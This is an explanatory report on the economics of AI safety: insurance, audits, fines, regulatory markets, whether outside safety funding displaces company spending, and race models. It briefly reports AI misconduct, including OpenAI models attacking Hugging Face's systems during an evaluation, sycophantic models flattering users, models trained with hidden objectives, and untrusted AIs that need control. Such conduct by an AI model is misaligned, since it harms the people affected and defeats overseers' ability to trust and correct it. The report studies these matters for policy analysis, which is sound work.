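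Trout (2024) would make the government the insurer. Developers of the largest models would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, and independent experts would help model the risk. Because the government would collect the fee before any disaster, the scheme would work even against a company that could not pay for the damage. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Effective compute is easy to measure, but the fee would be the same for careful and careless developers with runs of the same size. It may also miss some of the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which weakens any rule based on training compute.

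### Audits

Insurers, courts and customers would benefit from a reliable account of how safe a company's models are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts provide one by checking developers' claims against information the public can't see. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. According to the paper, even the best current outside assessments lack features standard in older industries.

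Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the audits must be annual and that the bill passed with broad support.

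These are compliance audits, so they are weaker than they sound. Fathom, which promotes a rival system of licensed verifiers, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that state laws requiring developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks leave them "grading their own homework". An auditor can then confirm that a company followed its framework without finding out whether its model is safe. The criticism is fair, although Fathom has an interest in making it. It also fits Redwood's argument, since a company that expects an audit has a reason to promise only what it can easily prove.

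Better access would help. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google could not see the outside evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare a model for them. AVERI, the auditing institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, supported the Illinois bill. Its head, Miles Brundage, formerly worked at OpenAI and co-wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register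 with the state, and may not audit their own earlier work or a company in which they have a conflicting interest. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations.

The incentive to hire such an auditor is modest. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), gave developers civil immunity for models that a private body had certified. Another earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Dropping these terms preserved victims' rights but left developers with less reason to take part.

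California does require audits for one type of product, companion chatbots. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119, signed a day later, requires independent child safety audits of the companies that run them. Newsom has also asked for recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, on stationing verifiers inside leading AI companies. As of December, the general audits in Illinois are more than a year away, and those in California remain voluntary.

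### Fines

A regulator can fine a company for neglecting a precaution even if no one has been hurt yet, and doesn't have to prove that a particular model caused a particular injury. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking their duties.

The $1 billion safety measure was worth $0.4 billion to the company, so the company will buy it only if the expected fine for not doing so is at least $0.6 billion. If the company's turnover is $50 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, which is enough if the company thinks it has at least a 40% chance of paying it in full. If its turnover is $10 billion, the largest possible fine is $0.3 billion, and the company would rather pay that than buy the measure, even if it were certain to be caught.

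Fines are therefore more useful against neglect of cheap precautions than of expensive ones. They also require a regulator to specify the duty in advance, which again means picking the right precaution, and to notice when a company breaks it. A requirement to document risks is simple to enforce, but enforcing a requirement to reduce them takes the same knowledge that insurers and auditors lack.

### Regulatory markets

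Gillian Hadfield, another co-author of *The Role of Cooperation*, has developed a proposal meant to supply that knowledge. She first worked on it with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In her proposal, called a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government holds them to its safety standards. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules can't keep up.

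Ball favours a voluntary version, summarised in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, in which developers who meet a licensed body's standards gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This gives companies a strong reason to join, but it also removes much of the pressure that liability puts on them. If the standards are too low, the victims of misuse bear the losses.

One version of the idea has become law, and another is before Congress. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help a company in court but won't fully shield it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that has not passed, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors, a Republican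 and a Democrat, were still revising it in late November.

In most of these schemes the developer chooses and pays its own verifier. LawAI objects that this gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which also took fees from the firms whose products they assessed. Competition improves a service when customers can tell good from bad, but a strict verifier and a lax one may have identical records until a catastrophe occurs, and the lax one is cheaper and more pleasant to deal with. A government could assign verifiers or inspect their work, but it would then need much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

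LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that judges a risk badly loses its own money. This is an improvement for moderate harms, but a $5 trillion disaster would bankrupt both the insurer and the developer, possibly after the insurer had profited from premiums for many years. Insurers could also keep independent verifiers honest, though a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't enter the market until those verifiers give them a trusted basis for judging catastrophic risk.

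### Costly, badly aimed or protective of incumbents

Opponents of regulation don't have to deny that markets fail. They can argue that the available rules would make matters worse.

One complaint is that rules protect large companies from small ones. Contrary Research's *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect*, which comes from an investment firm, describes much AI safety talk as an attempt by incumbents to shield themselves from competition. A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on a start-up. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Legislators can reduce this burden by exempting small firms, as Illinois did with its $500 million threshold. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports that critics attacked that law anyway.

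A threshold doesn't help with conflicting laws. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a federal law, warns in CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that a costly mixture of state laws would hurt start-ups. The FRONTIER Act's text would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party auditing, but one sponsor proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. The choice between these approaches could decide whether Illinois can keep its audits.

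Colorado shows that companies can spend money preparing for rules that never take effect. Its broad AI law of 2024 was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but in May the state replaced it with a narrower one that applies from January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the replacement has no annual impact assessments and no duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It also drops a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations. Firms that built testing programmes to earn that defence may be safer as a result, but they can no longer use it. Ball fears the opposite, that early rules will last too long and lock society into a bad arrangement.

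Stout objects that danger usually comes from particular capabilities and from who can use them, so general oversight of AI systems is an indirect way to reduce it. He would consider identity checks, like those banks perform, for customers who want access to the most sensitive capabilities, along with clear rules against specific kinds of misuse. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely, and worries that a small group of licensed verifiers would slow this down. His approach has clear advantages against criminals and hostile states, but it does much less about faults that arise without a malicious customer, as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation.

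Baker's model gives a rough idea of how wasteful a rule can be and still be worth having. He considers a case in which each dollar that regulation forces a company to spend does only half as much good as a dollar it spends by choice. On his figures, society would then do best with about $45 million of safety spending, which would leave $17 million of expected damage. The combined cost of $62 million is about half the $122 million that society bears when the company is left to itself. Society would do better with no rule only if compelled spending were less than 8% as effective as voluntary spending. That margin is generous, but it assumes the 1 in 10,000 risk, and it leaves out what society loses if a rule delays useful products or keeps new competitors out.

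## The view that outside safety work should go where companies will not

Suppose an AI provider plans to spend $10 million this year on protection against prompt injection. Each of those dollars saves it at least a dollar in lost business, but the next one would save less than a dollar. A charity then develops $3 million worth of the same protection and gives it away. The provider can cut its own budget to $7 million and be as well protected as before. The charity has made no one more secure and has in effect given the provider $3 million, some of which will probably go towards making its models more capable.

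People who hold this view conclude that governments, charities and universities should pay for work that companies have little reason to do. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) gave similar advice in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Because alignment work has commercial value, they wanted public-interest institutions to support specifically the work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. This advice assumes that outsiders can predict which problems companies will work on, but not that companies will make AI safe. The case for avoiding the problems companies will work on also assumes that companies spend less when somebody else pays.

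### When outside money replaces company money

A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do some of the safety work first, the company earns less from its next safety dollar and spends it elsewhere. In an extreme case of a formal model discussed in *Notes on Risk Compensation*, a lab responds to better safety work by taking so much more risk that the chance of survival doesn't change.

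The same reasoning applies to careers. If a researcher turns down a job training models to refuse harmful requests, the company will hire someone else, so taking the job contributes only the difference between the two people's work. That difference may still be important. A researcher who worries about catastrophes might notice that a fix has taught the model to hide its bad behaviour, while a less worried replacement might be satisfied with the improved test score.

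Outside safety work fully replaces a company's own only if the company would otherwise have done much the same work, at about the same time and with similar results. That is plausible for a filter against a known attack, but less so for a new idea, which may make protection more effective per dollar and so persuade the company to buy more of it. Supporters of the argument offer no measurement of how much AI companies cut their safety budgets when outsiders pay, so the argument is better evidence that companies cut back than of how much they do.

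They also concede that funders have probably not wasted much money this way so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do the safety work most relevant to catastrophes. They think that reason grew much stronger after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes as the first publicly known attack of its kind. If they are right, a project that deserved a charity's money in 2024 may no longer do so.

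### Incidents as a thermostat

Substitution can also work through public alarm. Visible incidents worry companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work or stricter rules. As incidents become rarer, people relax and safety efforts slacken until incidents become common again. If this is right, a charity that prevents visible incidents also reduces the alarm that would have made others act. This could happen even if no company would have done the charity's particular project.

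How much a charity achieves by funding safety work depends on how much companies cut their own spending in response. Suppose there would be 20 incidents a year without any safety spending, and every $1 million spent prevents one of them. Companies spend $1 million for each incident that still happens, so they end up spending $10 million, and 10 incidents remain. If the charity adds $4 million, companies cut their spending to $8 million and eight incidents remain. The charity has prevented two incidents, instead of the four it would have prevented if companies had kept spending $10 million.

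Now suppose companies spend $9 million per incident. Without the charity, they spend $18 million a year and two incidents still happen, while with it they spend $14.4 million and 1.6 happen. The charity's $4 million now prevents only 0.4 incidents a year. Preventive work therefore has almost no effect if companies react very strongly to incidents, but loses only part of its effect if they react moderately.

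Some supporters even think such work could be slightly harmful. They hope that frightening but limited incidents will persuade governments to agree a treaty before AI systems become powerful enough to take over. They therefore think companies should hold back some measures for controlling their models until the models would be dangerous without them. But companies may not know when that is, and these supporters say they are unsure how long the measures would take to introduce.

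### Whether small incidents prevent large ones

A warning shot is a limited failure that alerts people to a much larger danger. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that pauses, restrictions on deployment and mandatory oversight may become politically possible only after a concrete incident, because governments find it easier to respond to failures than to forecasts. What followed the Hugging Face attack gives this some support. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and Lieu cited the attack as a reason for it, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill is still far from becoming law.

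People may also draw the wrong lesson from early failures, or none. Gwern argues that these failures will look amateurish, even adorable, like a small child's threat to kill someone. People waiting for a warning shot can dismiss each one because it did no real harm. If an AI system breaks into a computer network, governments might respond with better cybersecurity rules and do nothing about the loss of control that made the break-in possible.

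Companies don't necessarily learn much either. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Its example is sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it led to psychosis and suicide.

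The thermostat argument also depends on people relaxing when incidents become rare, and there is less evidence for this half of it. A company that installs better access controls after an attack might keep them through several years without another, and a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. Each incident could then raise the level of safety permanently. That would make incidents more useful as warnings, but it would also keep preventive measures from wearing off.

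Even if providers eventually become careless enough to cancel out outside safety work, that work can still benefit people in the meantime. Suppose a university's defence halves the number of leaked payroll files for three years before leaks return to their old level. The employees whose bank details stayed private during those years have still gained. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* rejects hoping for disasters at all, because safety work exists to prevent them. Tolerating incidents definitely harms their victims, while the benefit to everyone else is speculative, so the case for it needs better evidence than it has.

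Researchers can also demonstrate a danger before it harms anyone. For example, they can build a simple model that deceives its users, show officials what it does, and test whether existing safety methods remove the deception. Such a demonstration may frighten people less than a real attack, but researchers can choose which danger to show and study the failure in detail.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* makes a related argument that doesn't depend on incidents. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes they are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem is unsolved. Solving it would therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time for the problems they don't understand. The post concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe. It also concludes that explaining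 a problem that leaders and policymakers don't yet understand may be almost as good as solving it.

Several readers objected that leaders don't wait for visible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy anyway, solving a visible problem makes the deployed system safer without speeding up deployment. The post also mentions the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve the visible problems of current models to learn how to solve the obscure ones.

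### What three companies published

A funder who accepts the substitution argument needs to know what companies are already doing. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024, on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then assigned each paper to the field that fitted it best.

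| Field | Aim | Papers | Share | What Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% | Continued interest |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% | Continued interest |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 | 13% | Continued interest |
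| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | Continued interest |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Build AI on different principles that make it safer from the start | 2 | 3% | Little change |
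| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | 1% | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% | Little change |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

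The four largest fields account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern with three incentives. A company may want a better reputation among customers and potential employees, it may need to comply with regulation, or the research may make its models more useful. Only reputation and usefulness are market incentives as this report defines them, so some of the research might not happen without regulation. The analysis leaves out the values of managers and staff, which might lead a company to do more than its incentives suggest.

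Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot more helpful, less offensive and less likely to produce illegal content. But research on human feedback also includes speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick benefits. A funder could therefore be right to support debate even though human feedback has more papers than any other field.

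Incentives explain interpretability research less well. Customers rarely notice it, and it might encourage governments to pass rules that depend on it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that understanding models better could help companies improve them, but also that the number of interpretability papers may reflect Anthropic's values and history, since Anthropic wrote most of them.

Only ten papers are about robustness, but Delaney and colleagues think the area is less neglected than that count suggests. Companies have good reason to keep some of their robustness research private, because publishing their defences could help attackers. They also have strong reasons to do the research. A more robust Bing chatbot would have spared Microsoft the Sydney episode, and surgical robots and driverless cars have to be very reliable before anyone can use them. Robustness can reduce a model's best performance,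 but Delaney and colleagues think this loss, called an alignment tax, will often be worth accepting.

### Fields that companies were expected to leave alone

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain reluctant to work on model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Their reasons differ.

A company that builds a deceptive model in order to study it may alarm the public and give legislators a reason to act. It may also create evidence against itself, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if the company knew how its products could be unsafe. Because the models are simple, studying them teaches the company little about how to improve its best products. Delaney and colleagues noted, however, that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the field and might continue despite these incentives.

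Anthropic did continue. In March 2025 it published an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. This goes against the general forecast but fits the exception for Anthropic. It also shows that it is risky to predict a company's research from incentives alone.

The obstacle to multi-agent safety is that it may be unclear who is to blame when systems from several companies interact badly. A simple automated example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as companies sold more AI agents, but thought that unclear blame would continue to discourage research. The Hugging Face attack has weakened that reason in one respect, because the agents that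 worked together all belonged to OpenAI, which clearly had to answer for them. Blame would still be unclear if an accountancy firm's assistant and a bank's assistant, built on different providers' models, together sent money to the wrong account.

Safety by design offers companies little in the near future because it would mean moving away from methods they already use successfully. One part of it, agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to build safer systems on them. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). These figures cover the whole research field, so they don't directly measure what companies did, but they show that outsiders had not made the subject a priority either.

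A field can be neglected because companies can't profit from it, or because researchers doubt that it will work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a leading supporter of agent foundations, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time. By contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to another part of safety by design, through a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees. Delaney and colleagues warn that their count can't identify good funding opportunities by itself, because it doesn't measure how promising each field is.

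### Later counts

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They added Meta and Microsoft to the three companies Delaney and colleagues had studied, and compared all five with six American universities. They also included research on what happens after a company releases a model, which the earlier study had left out.

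Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked there. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion and invented facts, or with uses such as medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or face a lawsuit.

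But only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with these subjects, and universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives can't explain the whole gap. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks, and note that outsiders lack data on how people use AI systems.

The individual subjects fit the substitution argument better than the total does. About 1.6% of the companies' papers mention invented facts, coding errors or similar faults, compared with 0.8% of the universities' papers. But only 0.5% of the companies' papers mention misinformation, compared with 1.5% of the universities'. Invented facts harm the provider's own customers, whereas misinformation often harms other people. These figures come from word searches of titles and abstracts, and some of the counts are very small, so they are only suggestive.

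Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* examined how each company's priorities had changed by using an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The estimated share devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke suggests that Anthropic may have kept up its safety research while its product staff began to publish more, which would lower the share.

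The subjects of safety research have changed too. *Whose Safety?* reports that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33%. It links the shift to the spread of chatbots. Companies have good reason to fund some of this growing work themselves, which should worry anyone who accepts the substitution argument. However, the figures don't separate company papers from university papers, and according to the paper, the shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers.

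### What a count of papers misses

Commenters soon found gaps in the count by Delaney and colleagues. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that it had missed about half of the company's interpretability work. He listed three papers that were clearly relevant and others that would count under a broader definition. One of the authors replied that neither of the study's search methods had found them, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently.

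Companies also differ in what they call a paper. The count included Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but it excluded DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just as good. He also complained that the category "enhancing human feedback" was so broad that it included almost any paper about aligning a model after its initial training. The field's 39% share may therefore partly result from how the study defined it.

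Finke's figures have a similar problem. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the analysis had not searched. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Companies also keep most of their work on improving chatbots secret, so the published share doesn't measure how they divide their staff or money.

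Titles are also hard to classify because "safety" can mean many things. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 OpenAI web articles and 180 publications, and found that OpenAI used "AI safety" to cover a wide range of concerns in the articles. A company can increase the share of its work that appears to be about safety by changing its vocabulary.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, a post about the first study, makes the more basic objection that counting papers ignores their quality. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop the idea of controlling untrusted AIs, also rejected counting. He thought that researchers outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety in total than those inside. This is one expert's judgement, but if he is right, a few outside projects can matter a great deal even in a field where companies publish heavily.

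### Reasons to do work that companies also do

Outsiders can check what companies say about themselves. A company has a reason to design tests that look rigorous but are easy for its models to pass, and testers it pays have the same motive to be lenient as paid verifiers. Delaney and colleagues therefore favour public and charitable support for safety evaluations regardless of how much companies spend on them. If a company and a university both test the same model and their results agree, the university's work is still useful because it gives customers more reason to believe the results.

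Checking is becoming more important as companies do more of the research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that safety research is moving from universities to AI companies and well-funded non-profits. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, though the paper emphasises the value of companies' data and skilled researchers.

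Outsiders need access to do this job well. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, the team that failed could only question the model, without access to its inner workings or training data. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records of how people use their systems, with limited samples for academics and more for accredited auditors, in return for protection from some lawsuits. Even companies' own studies leave gaps. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations while protecting privacy, covers users of its app but not businesses that build on its models, so it would miss an assistant like Alice's.

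Outsiders can also publish defences that every company can use. Suppose a new defence would cost $6 million to develop and be worth $2 million to each of five providers. No provider would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $10 million. They could share the cost, but rivals may struggle to agree on who pays. A university that develops and publishes the defence creates $4 million more in value than it spends, before counting any benefit to the public. Its work would replace company spending only if the providers would otherwise have paid for the defence. Publication is less attractive when attackers could use the published details to defeat the defence.

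Some research is worth starting before companies want it. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs, and a commenter asked why they hadn't listed it among the fields that companies would leave alone. They explained that companies would probably take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. Outside money would then increase what companies spend on safety rather than replace it. The benefit would depend largely on how much sooner companies started. A charity would achieve little by funding a result that a company would have published within a few months, but a method that is ready several years early could protect people from systems that companies would otherwise have released without it.

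## Whether competition raises or lowers spending on safety

Suppose two AI companies plan to release new models in June, and one postpones to September to do more safety tests. The other has the better product all summer, and the careful company may never win back the customers it loses. Each company therefore has a reason to cut its testing if it expects the other to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which all the companies spend less on safety than they would like and end up in much the same relative positions.

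According to the racing argument, competition lowers spending on safety because safety work slows a company down. But competition can also raise that spending. If two travel agencies have chatbots that give bad advice, the one that fixes its chatbot first can take business from the other. Economic models of these two situations reach opposite conclusions, largely because they differ on whether safety slows a company down or saves it money.

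### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the racing argument mathematically. N teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

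A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/N chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/N of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

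s = μ/(eN)

If μ/(eN) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(eN). With μ = 1 and e = 1, that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), it would be zero for two teams and 60% for five. Competition is therefore not always dangerous in this model, and the danger depends heavily on how much each team minds losing.

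In the model, teams are less safe when they know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2. If they know nothing about capabilities, they take full precautions. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a weak team takes fewer precautions to make up for its low capability. If each also knows the other's capability, the chance rises to 42%, because the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

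More teams usually mean more risk. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These results show how much safety a team would give up if safety slowed AI companies down. They can't establish that it does, because the score c − s is built on that assumption. Each team in the model also chooses its precautions once, whereas real companies can speed up or slow down in response to one another.

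*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the firms are level, both pause unless their systems are too far ahead of what safety research can handle, in which case they race. Voluntary pauses would therefore fail when they were most needed.

Later work also casts doubt on the idea that competitors are safer when they know less about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A company may agree to slow down only if it can see whether its rival has done the same. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no such agreement to protect, so secrecy only removes a reason to take risks.

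In standard investment theory, the larger a company's loss from an irreversible mistake would be, the more it gains by waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this doesn't hold for a disaster that would hit all competitors alike. If a rival's system would ruin a company as surely as its own would, the company can't protect itself by letting the rival go first. This argument is convincing if the rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, but much less so if waiting would persuade the rival to wait too or give it time to make its system safer.

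Some experiments have tested how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two players run competing companies. In each round, safe development moves a company forward 1 step and unsafe development moves it 1.5. Over an average race of nine rounds, a company that always chooses unsafe development would move 13.5 steps, while one that always chooses safe development would move nine. But each unsafe choice raises the risk that the company loses all its winnings at the end.

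*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race of this kind chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so their choices didn't just reflect how much risk they liked to take. This is good evidence that a race can make people less careful, but weaker evidence about AI companies, which have customers, safety staff and lawyers, and may not gain 50% in speed by being careless.

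### A market in which safety saves money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an ordinary market instead of a race. One provider sells access to its AI model to several downstream firms, which compete for the same customers. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost an agency money through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider does not pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model.

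The model has four stages, and at each of them every company tries to maximise its own profit.

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

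cost = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain even with perfect safety training. The rest is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, which falls as the firm and the provider collect more safety data. The firm pays for more data until the next piece would cost more than it saves, which gives a simple rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

| Symbol | Meaning |
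|---|---|
| k | The amount of safety data a firm collects |
| k* | The amount that is most profitable for the firm |
| k_m | The firm's target for safety data from all sources |
| n | The provider's safety data, counted so that n = 1 means no additional training |
| ρ | How well the provider's data suit the firm's own task, between 0 and 1 |
| n^ρ | What the provider's data are worth to the firm, measured in units of the firm's own data |
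| b | The size of the accident costs that training can reduce |
| β | How quickly those costs fall as the data grow |
| A | How much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises |
| λ | What the firm pays for each unit of its own data |

The firm has a target for the total amount of safety training and pays for whatever the provider hasn't already done. If the provider has met the target, the firm pays nothing.

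When β = 1, the target is the square root of bA/λ. If bA/λ is 400, for example, the target is 20. Reaching it removes 95% of the accident costs that would remain without additional training. The firm leaves the other 5% because preventing those accidents would cost it more than the accidents do.

Economists of information security have used similar reasoning. Tsoy points out that the formula for accident costs is mathematically identical to one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of a security breach. In their model, a company weighs the cost of more protection against the breaches it would prevent, so even a sensible company accepts some risk. Tsoy also explains how the best level of spending depends on the market, including the number of competitors and how similar their products are.

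### When one company's safety work replaces another's

Suppose a firm's target k_m is 20 and the provider's contribution n^ρ is 8, so the firm collects the other 12 units of data itself. If the provider raises its contribution to 12, the firm cuts its own to 8, and the total stays at 20. The provider's extra contribution saves the firm money but doesn't make its product safer. The total rises only once the provider contributes more than 20.

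This substitution worries people who want outside money to pay for what companies won't. Tsoy doesn't model charities, but a charity that gave every firm 4 units of ready-made safety data would have the same effect as the provider. A charity that invented a cheaper way to collect the data would instead make the firm's product safer, because halving λ raises the target from 20 to about 28 when β = 1.

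### How competition changes the target

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are mostly a transfer from one firm to another. Competing firms therefore aim for more safety than would maximise their combined profit.

The size of this effect depends on γ, which measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms, γ = 0.8 and β = 1, each firm's target is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to this market and to one with two firms, with values scaled so that the five-firm target is 20.

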